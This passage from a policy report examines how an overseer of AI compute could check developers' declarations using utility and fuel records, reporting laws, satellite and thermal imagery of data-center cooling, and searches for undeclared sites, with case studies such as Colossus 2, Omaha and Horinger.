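In Virginia, the utility told Vantage Data Centers it would have to wait many years for a grid connection. Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines and has run its site entirely on them since September 2025. An overseer who relied on grid purchases would find none and might conclude that the site was empty. Vantage plans to connect to the grid eventually, and its grid purchases will then jump even if it doesn't add any chips.

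Fuel, emissions and permit records can partly replace the missing bill:

| Record | Who writes it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Gas invoices and pipeline meter readings | Gas supplier or pipeline company | Fuel delivered |
| Emissions measurements | The operator or a testing firm, for the regulator | Roughly how much fuel the turbines burned and, if continuous, when |
| Turbine sales and leases | Manufacturer or rental company | Generating capacity and delivery dates |
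| Air permit | State or local regulator | Permitted turbines, often with limits on hours, fuel or emissions |
| Generator output readings | The operator | Electricity generated |

Gas invoices are the closest substitute, because an outside company writes them and needs an accurate figure to get paid. The overseer still needs to know the turbines' efficiency. If they turn 35% of the gas's energy into electricity, the developer must burn about 3,700 GWh of gas to generate 1,300 GWh. If their true efficiency were 38%, the same gas would produce another 110 GWh, enough for nine runs of 10^25 FLOP. The generators' output readings avoid this problem, but the operator records them, so the overseer should compare them with the gas invoices.

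Carbon dioxide is the best emission for estimating how much gas a turbine burns, because it rises almost in proportion to the gas burned. Nitrogen oxide emissions also depend heavily on the turbine's pollution controls. National emissions data may not help, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases its main plant database on plants that supply the grid. Guidi and colleagues warn that the database may omit on-site generation.

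A permit can help show when a site began computing, though it doesn't prove that a turbine ran. Microsoft's supplier Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant in New Jersey. Nebius is due to deliver computing capacity there in nine stages, seven of which depend on the plant. If Microsoft declared work from those seven stages before the plant had a permit, the overseer would have good reason to ask where the power came from.

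Announcements are much less reliable than permits. Fermi America says on its website that its Project Matador is under construction, but Cleanview's satellite images show no noticeable construction for months, and Fermi hasn't signed a tenant. Cleanview expects data centers to have between 5 and 13 GW of their own generating capacity by the end of 2027, depending on how many projects are delayed.

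Backup generators usually run only for tests and outages. Fuel deliveries can show whether an operator has used them for longer. In Iowa, data centers must report their backup fuel and electricity purchases to the state's tax department each year, according to Compute Law Blog.

### Who may see a customer's electricity data

In the United States, the utility and its customer can see the customer's meter data. Outsiders generally need the customer's consent or a legal order, though the rules vary by state. State utility regulators can often require data from the companies they supervise, but may have to keep it confidential. Some data center operators also make local utilities sign nondisclosure agreements. Compute Law Blog describes such agreements for water use.

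Data center operators in Texas have been reluctant to publish this information. In a recent audit, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 400 data center projects a survey of over 250 questions, some about power supply and ownership, and required them to attest that their answers were accurate. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% responded. When ERCOT asked for permission to publish individual answers, only six projects had agreed by 3 December. ERCOT then offered to publish each site's county instead of its coordinates.

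The European Union's 2019 Electricity Directive lets member states decide who besides the customer may access meter data and on what terms. Third parties such as energy service companies typically need the customer's permission.

An AI overseer could avoid most of these restrictions by requiring each developer, as part of its declaration, to authorize its utilities to send interval data directly to the overseer. This would also prevent the developer from editing the data. If a landlord holds the electricity account, the landlord would have to sign the authorization too.

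### Reporting rules and bills in Congress

Under the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and detailed rules adopted in 2024, operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report to a European database every year. They report the site's total energy use and the energy used by its IT equipment, from which an overseer could calculate PUE. The Commission publishes only figures combined across sites and keeps individual sites' data confidential.

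The United States had no federal law requiring private data centers to report their energy use as of May 2026, according to Compute Law Blog. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has tried several times to collect the data. In a 2021 pilot, the EIA approached 50 buildings and completed 12 interviews, and only one of 20 private data centers responded. In 2024, it began an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners but halted it after two companies sued, as Kearney reported for Reuters.

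In March 2026, EIA launched three more voluntary pilot surveys, in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies in those places and asked each to report on at least one data center. The agency told senators in April that it planned a mandatory survey afterwards, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Warren and Senator Josh Hawley had argued that a 1974 law already lets EIA demand data from major energy users.

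EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover sites designed for at least 1 MW of IT power, with about 1,400 respondents. That threshold is low enough for an AI overseer, since a site that size could run about 690 H100s, which would need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. But the notice doesn't say whether companies must respond. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and EIA plans to conduct the survey later that year.

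Even a mandatory EIA-872 survey would be of limited use for checking a single developer's declarations. Data center companies would supply the figures themselves, and EIA would publish only totals. The federal confidentiality law that covers the survey also limits the use of individual answers to statistical work, so EIA couldn't pass them to an AI regulator.

Reports from utilities would be more independent. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill mainly about permits for energy projects, would have EIA add computing sites to Form 861, its annual survey of the electricity industry. The source for this is 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that relies on the legal site JD Supra. The Senate passed the bill 62–33 and the House passed it 249–176. In early December 2026 it was waiting for President Trump's signature, and Mother Jones' *Congress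 passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) expected him to sign it.

PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and a dozen other states, proposed a registry of large power users in July (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has since approved a requirement that utilities report users of 50 MW or more, according to 商傳媒. A site just under that limit could still hold more than 28,000 H100s and complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days.

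Several other bills would require data centers to report directly:

- The Data Center Oversight Act would have EIA collect and publish each site's ownership and energy use, with fines of up to $1 million a day for companies that fail to report or mislead the agency. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, describes it as a response to local concern about bills and water use.
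- The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act would require annual reports to the EPA from AI sites above 50 MW. The reports would be public except for confidential business information. The House bill went to two committees after its introduction in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).
- The Data Center Transparency Act would have EIA collect energy data every six months but publish only state totals.

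The Data Center Oversight Act would help an AI overseer most, because it would link a named owner to the energy use of a particular site. None of these three bills had become law by early December. The current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to introduce them again.

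## Estimating a known site's capacity from satellite and aerial images

A data center turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat is usually outdoors. An overseer who can't get meter readings for a site can buy a satellite image, count the cooling units and estimate how much computing the building could support. The actual load may be much lower than this capacity.

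The images cost little compared with the sites they show. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of two sites by a trained imagery analyst, reports prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. A recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars in total.

### From cleared land to chips

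Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers turn images into an estimate of computing capacity:

1. Date the construction. Researchers compare images over months or years to find out when crews cleared the land, put on the roof and finished the work around the building. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels 10 meters wide, are good enough for much of this.
2. Identify the type of cooling.
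3. Count the cooling units and the fans on each. This works best with pixels of 30 cm or less.
4. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, using features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area.
5. Multiply by the number of units and divide by a "cooling overhead" to get IT power.
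6. Infer the chips from the site's owner and opening date, unless the company has disclosed them.

AI data centers mostly use three types of cooling, sometimes in combination. Evaporative cooling towers remove heat by evaporating some of their water, and each has a few very large fans. Air-cooled chillers work like refrigerators and have many small fans, 24 per unit at OpenAI's site in Abilene. Dry coolers, which Epoch AI also calls air-cooled condensers, blow outside air over coils of warm fluid and often stand in long arrays.

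Epoch AI divides by an overhead because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* gives a rule of thumb that cooling uses 60–80% of a data center's non-IT electricity. That leaves 20–40% for electrical losses, lighting and other uses, or 4–8% of IT power at a PUE of 1.2. The example developer's 145 MW of IT equipment would then need enough cooling to remove roughly 151 to 157 MW of heat.

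The assumed chip type can change the estimate more than an error in counting fans. Epoch AI assumes that chips go into use about a quarter after they are sold. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of the two newest generations of Google's own chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) assigns 79 MW of IT power to each building on a campus in Nebraska, but estimates 40,000 H100e for the first building, which opened in 2024, and 111,000 for the third, which opened in 2026.

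The same step widens the estimated gap between a site in China and one in the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power, about 18% as much as Colossus 2 near Memphis. But its estimated computing capacity is only 7% of Colossus 2's, because Epoch AI assumes that it uses Huawei's less efficient chips.

An overseer who already has a declaration can compare it with the images at an earlier step. The overseer can estimate how much power the declared chips should need, then check whether the site has enough cooling for that much power, or far more than enough.

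Misjudging when a building started operating can also cause large errors. Epoch AI judged that Omaha's first building was operational in April 2024 because its roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked finished for five. If a building with 79 MW of H100s had started three months earlier than estimated, the overseer would miss about 119 million chip-hours, enough for 15 training runs of 10^25 FLOP.

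### Seven cooling towers in Omaha

At one of the Omaha buildings, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters in diameter. It used its model to estimate that the towers could remove 210.5 MW of heat, or about 30 MW each.

A permit document gives the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry counts three gallons per minute as one cooling tower "ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

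144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. This is good evidence that Epoch AI's model can estimate a cooling tower's capacity from a photograph, but it doesn't test the conversion from cooling capacity to IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, cooling of 210.5 MW should correspond to 175 to 210 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI lists only 79 MW for the building. Cleanview's *Omaha* gives 87 MW for the campus's first building but doesn't specify whether this includes cooling.

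Google may have installed spare towers, or towers large enough for hotter chips in the future. Epoch AI also used regulatory filings and data on Google's chips for its Omaha estimates, which probably led it to the lower number. An overseer who had only the image and the formula would overestimate the building's capacity by at least 96 MW. If the building held H100s, that would mean counting 66,000 chips that don't exist, enough for about 73 runs a year of 10^25 FLOP each.

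Errors of this kind can spread between sites. Epoch AI cites the Omaha permit as a source for another campus because the two data centers are similar. If Omaha's towers were unusually large for its computing load, or if 79 MW was too low, the estimate for the second campus could be wrong for the same reason.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI reports several tests of its cooling model. The table applies each result to a site whose IT power the model estimates at 145 MW, the amount the example developer needs for 100,000 H100s.

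| Test | Result | Possible true value for an estimate of 145 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Product specifications | Cooling capacity up to 2 times higher or lower than predicted | 73–290 MW |
| Reference values for real sites, after tuning | Predictions between 77% and 118% of the reference | 123–188 MW |
| IT power estimates in general | 80% within a factor of 1.4 | 104–203 MW |

The range from product specifications is widest because the same unit can remove different amounts of heat depending on how the operator runs it. TechSpot attributes the uncertainty to fan speed, which isn't visible in a photograph. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice, and its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases, presumably including Omaha, where it obtained the true cooling capacity.

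The range of 77% to 118% probably overstates the model's accuracy. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the reference data itself. A model usually does better on the data it was tuned on than on new sites, so testing it on sites not used in the tuning would be fairer. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates, such as IT power calculated from a reported number of chips.

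The factor of 1.4 is the most useful for an overseer because it applies to any given estimate of IT power. But one estimate in five would be off by more than that. If the example developer had 140,000 H100s and declared 100,000, an estimate of 145 MW would appear to confirm the declaration. The 40,000 undeclared chips could complete 44 runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year.

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images had limited value for tracking computing power because it is hard to determine from them the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists, which summarizes their argument, considers this view conservative and thinks images can support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's results since then suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power. They still seem right about chips, since Epoch AI usually works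 out the chip type from sales data.

Researchers can narrow the range with evidence that doesn't depend on cooling. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, some from reports of the site's capacity and others from its cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. The 51 MW difference would power about 25,000 H100s in each building, enough for 28 runs a year of 10^25 FLOP each.

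Oracle's reported 618 MW for six Abilene buildings, or 103 MW each, provides another check. Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW per building is much higher, but it includes cooling and other overhead. Dividing it by 1.4, Epoch AI's default peak PUE for such sites, gives 105 MW of IT power, which is close to Oracle's figure if Oracle counted only IT equipment.

### Misidentified and invisible cooling

Misidentifying the type of cooling can ruin an estimate even if the researcher counts every fan correctly. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

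Evaporating water carries away so much heat that one cooling tower can replace many air-cooled units. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers in September 2025 and estimated they could support 200 MW. That is about 1.7 MW each, compared with 30 MW for an Omaha tower.

The researchers noticed the Fairwater error because the answer was absurd. A misidentification that led to a plausible answer, such as 300 MW for a 200 MW site, would be harder to spot. Knowing the owner's usual design helps, but owners make exceptions. Most Google campuses use evaporative cooling, but Epoch AI's *Google Storey County* (2026) describes a rare dry-cooled one in Nevada, where water is scarce.

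Designs also vary within a campus. At Meta's site in New Albany, Ohio, Cleanview found older cloud buildings, newer ones designed for AI, and tents powered by off-grid gas turbines. Applying one building's power density to the whole campus would give a misleading total, so an overseer should estimate each design separately and add up the results.

Estimating capacity from cooling fans doesn't work for standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. These buildings can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI excludes them from its cooling model, so the model's accuracy figures don't apply to them. It expects this building design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

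For an AWS site, the overseer would have to estimate capacity from permits, the substation and the backup generators, which appear in images as rows of plain rectangular boxes. Generators used to be a good guide to a data center's peak power because operators often installed enough to run the whole site. Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power, so adding up the generators could greatly underestimate their capacity.

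Some equipment is out of sight at other companies' sites too. The Federation of American Scientists notes that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and that substations in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may be as well. But images taken during construction can show the inside of a building before it has a roof. The overseer may be able to tell from the foundations how many rows of server racks the owner planned, and so estimate capacity without counting fans. Archive images are therefore worth buying even for a site that opened years ago.

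### Elon Musk's gigawatt

On 17 January 2026, Musk announced on X that xAI's Colossus 2 was operational. He called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and said it would reach 1.5 GW in April.

Epoch AI disputed this two days later in a post reproduced in ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026). It said the data center was running but probably wouldn't reach 1 GW until May, and that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, "even in winter conditions". The same cooling equipment can remove more heat when the air is cold.

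The visible equipment could cool about 350 MW, a figure also given in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Even if the model had underestimated cooling capacity by half, the site could have removed only 700 MW of heat, less than the claimed 1 GW would require. The estimate was therefore precise enough to contradict the claim, despite its wide margin of error.

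ITC.ua's report includes no reply from xAI. It mentions an answer from xAI's chatbot, Grok, agreeing that the launch might be happening in stages, but this is not a company statement.

The site's later history supports Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives a dated record:

| Date of image or estimate | What the site had | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers; gas turbines not fully connected | None yet |
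| 19 October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected; first cluster probably running | 239 MW |
| 13 January 2026 | First array of dry coolers almost complete, two more under way | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | First array running, second about half built | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW of IT power | 946 MW |

Much of the last column comes from the IPO filing of SpaceX, which now owns the site. The filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power" and a second of 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean server power and adds its usual 14%, which gives 239 MW for the first cluster. Because that figure is derived from the filing, an overseer can't treat their agreement as a test of the images. Epoch AI does say its cooling estimates were consistent with both clusters.

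The June figure is less certain. The filing described the next phase as at least 220,000 more GB300s and more than 400 MW. Epoch AI estimated that the site's cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and its on-site generation about 900 MW, and concluded from this that SpaceX had completed the expansion. Both estimates are somewhat below the 946 MW that Epoch AI lists. An overseer checking a declaration should probably use the lower figures alongside the listed one, since the site can't run all its chips at full power if it can't cool them. According to a letter from the congressman Frank Pallone (2026), the site went from 27 gas turbines to 57 between late March and early May, which supports the timing of the expansion.

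SpaceX has since reported 1.4 GW of company-wide computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Epoch AI's estimates for the two Colossus sites add up to about 1.29 GW of IT power, 8% less. If SpaceX's figure includes cooling, Epoch AI's total is too high, because 1.29 GW of IT equipment would need more than 1.5 GW of facility power even at a peak PUE of 1.2.

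Images were less useful for predicting when the site would grow. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1 GW of facility power in February 2026. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the site had about 690 MW in early April and 1.3 GW in mid-June. The first forecast was therefore at least two months too early, though Epoch AI later revised it to May, which was about right. An overseer should not count computing capacity that a site is only expected to have.

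### Construction claims in Ajman, Memphis and Texas

The Federation of American Scientists studied one site under construction and one in operation. The first was a 100 MW data center that Khazna was building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirmed this by showing the site's outline and disturbed soil.

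On 21 April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that workers hadn't finished laying the foundations. What looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that the announcement was either optimistic or deliberately timed to suggest faster progress, but acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

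Khazna originally said the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025, it gave December 2026 as the completion date for an "initial project phase". If a developer had declared computing at Ajman based on the first date, it would have been declaring work in a building that had no roof. An overseer could have caught the false declaration with ordinary images, without a cooling model.

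The second site was Colossus 1 in Memphis. The city's utility had published an annotated image labeling one substation as 8 MW and a second, planned one as 150 MW. The analyst saw a third substation about as large as the second and inferred that it could also supply 150 MW. The utility's announcements supported this estimate. xAI was receiving 150 MW, including 142 MW from the second substation, and was due to receive another 150 MW.

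A substation of similar size won't always have a similar capacity, and it may also serve other customers nearby. In this case, the utility's records were available to confirm the guess.

Estimates based on Colossus 1's cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now lists 340 MW of IT power, which fits the size of Anthropic's lease. These results are not independent confirmations of the cooling method, because the federation's analyst had helped annotate images for Epoch AI's database and used Epoch AI's calculations.

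Counting large objects in images is much more reliable than converting them to megawatts. At Colossus 1, aerial photographs had more effect than the capacity estimates. A flight in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, but xAI had permission for 15, according to the federation. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and by October a satellite image showed 12.

In April 2026, Fermi America's website said the company had completed the first stage of construction at Project Matador, its stalled development in Texas, but Cleanview found from satellite images that it hadn't begun vertical construction on any data center building. Fermi may have counted preparing the ground as the first stage, but a site without a data center building couldn't have supplied any of the compute in a developer's declaration.

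### Signs of operation in ordinary images

A finished building may still be empty, so Epoch AI looks for signs that it is running. One sign is a colored fringe around a cooling fan. Satellites often record different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each color. Epoch AI used such fringes as evidence that the first building at Huawei's Horinger site was operational in June 2025.

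Water vapor above cooling towers is another sign that a building is operating. In March 2026, Epoch AI saw vapor at Horinger's first building but none at a newer one, where a crane was still standing. In May, it saw moving fans and parked cars at the newer building and added 45 MW to its estimate of the site's IT power.

Images of turning fans are good for distinguishing a working building from an empty one, but weak for estimating its load. The fans turn whether the chips are running at 40% or 90% of capacity. Epoch AI's record also rises from zero to the building's estimated IT power on a single date, even if the operator installed the chips in stages.

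At a site with seven cooling towers per building, Epoch AI (2026) concludes that two buildings are running close to full capacity because vapor is coming from five of the seven towers at each. But visible vapor depends on temperature and humidity as well as load. Epoch AI estimates that each building has 79 MW of IT power, the same as each building at Omaha. If the towers are also like Omaha's, five of them could remove 150 MW of heat, well above a building's full load. The number of towers with visible vapor would then be a poor measure of how heavily the chips were being used.

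### Thermal images

A thermal camera records infrared radiation from warm surfaces, and software converts it to temperatures. The conversion requires an assumption about the surface material, because bare metal emits much less radiation than concrete at the same temperature. An analyst can avoid part of this problem by comparing new images with images of the same equipment taken before the site opened.

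It is easier to tell that a site is running than to measure its load, because temperature alone doesn't determine how much heat the site is removing. For air cooling:

heat removed = mass of air per second × heat capacity of air × rise in temperature

The fans must move about 10,000 kg of air per second to remove 100 MW of heat while warming the air by 10°C. If the load fell to 50 MW and the operator halved the airflow, the outgoing air would be just as warm. The surfaces around the fans would look about as warm from orbit, although the data center was doing about half as much work. If the site shut down completely, those surfaces would cool to near the temperature of their surroundings.

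Evaporative towers release much of their heat in water vapor, so they can appear cooler in a thermal image than dry coolers that remove the same amount of heat. An analyst who compared Omaha with Colossus 2 by temperature alone could easily misjudge which had the higher load.

Weather adds further errors. Clouds block thermal infrared, sunshine heats roofs whether or not the building is occupied, and wind or rain cools them. Clear nights are best because the sun's effect is smallest, though surfaces can stay warm for hours after sunset.

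Resolution matters because each pixel mixes the temperatures of everything inside it. SatVu sells thermal satellite images with pixels 3.5 meters wide. One of Omaha's large fans would be about one and a half pixels across, while the small fans on a chiller would blend into the equipment around them. A pixel half covered by machinery at 40°C and half by a roof at 20°C would show roughly 30°C.

SatVu makes stronger claims in its marketing. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says that heat signatures shift with workload and can reveal the start of operations days or weeks before an announcement. It also suggests using them to check whether an operator's claimed capacity is consistent with its thermal activity. The company advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", which is hard to believe because its sensor can't see through clouds.

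SatVu's example is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which it released in December 2025. According to SatVu, the image shows heat at the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). This makes it plausible that SatVu can tell which parts of a large site are active, but one image of a bitcoin mine doesn't show that the company can measure the load of an AI data center.

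SatVu's article does not compare its images with metered load, and nobody appears to have published such a calibration for AI data centers. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging as a subject for future research. It expects HotSat-2, a satellite SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, to show useful details of buildings and equipment.

An overseer with access to meter data could do the calibration itself by taking thermal images of a declared site at several known loads and in different weather, then testing whether the images predict the load on other days. The results would apply best to sites with the same kind of cooling. Drones could provide much finer detail. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to find out when a site is running and what equipment it has.

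Even uncalibrated thermal images can help test a claim that a building was idle. If its cooling equipment was warm on ten clear nights in March, the developer would have to explain why. But each image captures only a moment, and satellites follow predictable orbits, so a developer could pause a hidden job before a satellite passed, let the equipment cool and resume afterwards. Unannounced drone flights would make such pauses harder to plan.

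## Searching for data centers that nobody declared

An analyst has to find a site before counting its fans. An overseer who has the address can order a new image, look up the owner, ask the utility for meter data or send an inspector, and an estimate of the site's IT power will usually be within a factor of 1.4. To find a site without an address, the overseer has to search every place that could hold a data center, and the total will omit any site the search misses.

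An undeclared data center can be small. At the example developer's speed per chip, about 3,600 H100s would complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in three months. They would need about 5 MW of IT power, less than 4% of what the developer's 100,000 chips need, and would fit in part of an ordinary industrial building.

An overseer could buy images of a whole country, but most of the work would come after the purchase. At $15 per square kilometer, the bottom of the price range for commercial images, imaging the contiguous United States once would cost about $120 million. Suppose those images show 50,000 large industrial buildings, of which 20 are unknown data centers, and software wrongly flags 1% of the others. Inspectors would have to check about 500 false alarms to find at most 20 data centers.

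It is also hard to know what a failed search proves. If the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has a hidden site, and the search would find such a site 80% of the time, then finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%:

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02

If the search would find the site 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%. An overseer can't measure the success rate on undiscovered sites, but could roughly estimate it by giving the searchers a region, withholding the addresses of the data centers there, and counting how many they find. The estimate would probably be too high, because the owners of those data centers weren't trying to hide them.

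### From a lead to an address

Researchers avoid most of this work by starting from a lead. Epoch AI finds data centers through company announcements, news reports, social media, other databases and its own earlier list of GPU clusters. Its researchers learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from a New York Times report. They searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. In Ohio, while looking for a Meta site, they came across AWS and Microsoft data centers.

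An overseer looking for an undeclared site would have fewer announcements to go on but could use official records as well:

| Lead | Who has the records | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that a supplier delivered but no declaration includes | Chip and server makers, customs offices | Old stock and secondhand chips |
| New or enlarged power connections | Utilities and grid operators | Sites with their own power plants; factories that already had a large connection |
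| Building, water and air permits | Local and state governments | Places that don't publish permits; owners with unfamiliar names |
| Freshly cleared land | Anyone, from free satellite images | Existing buildings that the owner converts |

Unexplained chips are the most useful lead because the overseer can use them to estimate how much computing to look for. The 50,000 GPUs missing from the inventory of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, would need about 70 MW of IT power if they were H100s and roughly 100 MW if they were GB300s. The overseer could ask grid operators about new connections of that size. But the chips could be spread over ten sites of 10 MW each, or still be in a warehouse.

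Power and permit records can supply a data center's address. MISO, a grid operator in the central United States, reported large new loads in 2024, many of them data centers. Air permit applications often include the owner's name, the address, the number of planned buildings and even blueprints. Epoch AI also found a tax agreement useful for Goodnight, a site in Texas.

Analysts check images last, to confirm what is at the address. Epoch AI looks for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Any one of these is weak evidence alone, since factories also have substations and hospitals also have generators. The signs also vary by country. American substations are usually in the open, but Chinese ones are often inside a rectangular building with cables coming out, so an analyst who had studied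 only American sites could miss them.

After finding a data center, the overseer still has to learn who uses it, which is often secret when the chips are rented.

### Epoch AI's coverage of the world's AI computing

Epoch AI estimates that its data center database covered 45% of the AI computing deployed worldwide as of 6 November 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. Epoch AI compares the capacity of the sites it has mapped with a world total from its chip sales database. Both numbers are estimates, which helps explain the wide interval. Two months earlier, the figure was 44% across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

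The remaining 55% is mostly unmapped, but there is little reason to think its owners are hiding it. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, concentrates on the United States, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. A cloud company could have openly installed thousands of AI chips in a building from 2021, and the database might not include it.

The database is still a poor way to rule out an undeclared site. The world's stock at the end of 2025 was about 22 million H100e, so 45% coverage would leave about 12 million H100e without an address, with an interval of 5 million to 15 million. The example developer's chips would total less than 1% of that 12 million. An overseer can more safely use the database to find mapped sites that appear to be a developer's own but aren't in its declaration, and then ask the developer about them.

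Epoch AI identifies sites below 100 MW as a weak point, since they attract less attention and there are many of them. But a 100 MW site full of GB300s could provide about 120,000 H100e, more than the example developer's entire stock. There are also gaps where local governments don't put permits online and where buildings have no visible cooling, as in the standard AWS design. Better images wouldn't help much with such sites, so the overseer would need records from utilities and chip suppliers.

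### Horinger, a site with less paperwork

Epoch AI's work on Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows some of what researchers can learn about a site when few permits are public. Epoch AI built its timeline from satellite images, its cooling model, company statements and estimates of which chips Huawei had available. It also used a local government announcement for one building.

Crews began clearing land in three zones in October 2023, after an official ceremony. Buildings in only two of the zones later had enough cooling for AI chips. By August 2026, Epoch AI had seen moving fans at three buildings and estimated that the site had 170 MW of IT power and computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips. The third building accounted for about half of that computing power.

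The images did not show exactly when each building started operating. One building still had a crane over it in early March 2026 and had moving fans by 12 May. It added an estimated 22,000 H100e. Between those two dates, its chips could have completed about four runs of 10^25 FLOP if they worked as efficiently as the example developer's.

The lack of permits matters more for predicting what Huawei will build next. Epoch AI expects Building 2 to start operating in late December 2026, because the local government announced a "completion acceptance filing" in September and Epoch AI allowed three months to install the servers. It estimated that Building 6, the only new building under construction in August, would start operating in early 2028, based on how long earlier buildings took and on a similar Huawei campus. One report suggests that the campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings, but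 Epoch AI describes this as unconfirmed. In the United States, a permit application might have shown how many buildings the owner planned.

However, Huawei and local officials had announced the Horinger site, so it shows only that researchers can follow a known project without permit records. A government that wanted to hide a data center would presumably hold no ceremony and publish nothing about the building's completion.

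### Whether to start with chips or buildings

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted an international agreement under which states would locate existing AI chips and bring them under monitoring. The agreement would apply to any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 23 kW, far too little to stand out in satellite images or a utility's records, so states could not enforce the limit by searching for buildings.

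This order makes sense even if the limit is much higher. Buildings, transformers and cooling equipment have many uses and thousands of possible suppliers, but few companies can make advanced AI chips. Every hidden site needs chips, so the number of chips missing from the records limits the total computing at all hidden sites, however many there are and wherever they are. A search for buildings gives no such limit, because finding some hidden sites doesn't show whether there are more.

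Recorded chip losses show how far practice has been from this ideal. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e of computing were smuggled to China through 2025, about 3% of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's. An overseer relying on sales records to locate chips would have been badly wrong about how many were in China. Some chips were smuggled in very small lots, such as the few dozen that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and research institutes, most of which had ties to the government and its defense industry. A search for data centers would never find chips in a university laboratory.

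MIRI's proposal would be stricter than the system under which these losses occurred. When most of those chips went missing, no public authority kept a register of serial numbers, and sellers often relied on the buyer's word about where the chips were going. The losses are therefore weak evidence about how a well-run register would perform, but they strongly suggest that it would start with many chips whose location nobody knows.

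For those older chips, a search for buildings can help but can't replace the sales records. Epoch AI assumes that Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips. If the same 170 MW ran smuggled GB300s, the site would have about 200,000 H100 equivalents instead of 81,000, and might look no different from above. An overseer would do best to count chips first, work out how much power the missing ones would need, and then search for sites with that much power.

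### How much a prepared state could hide

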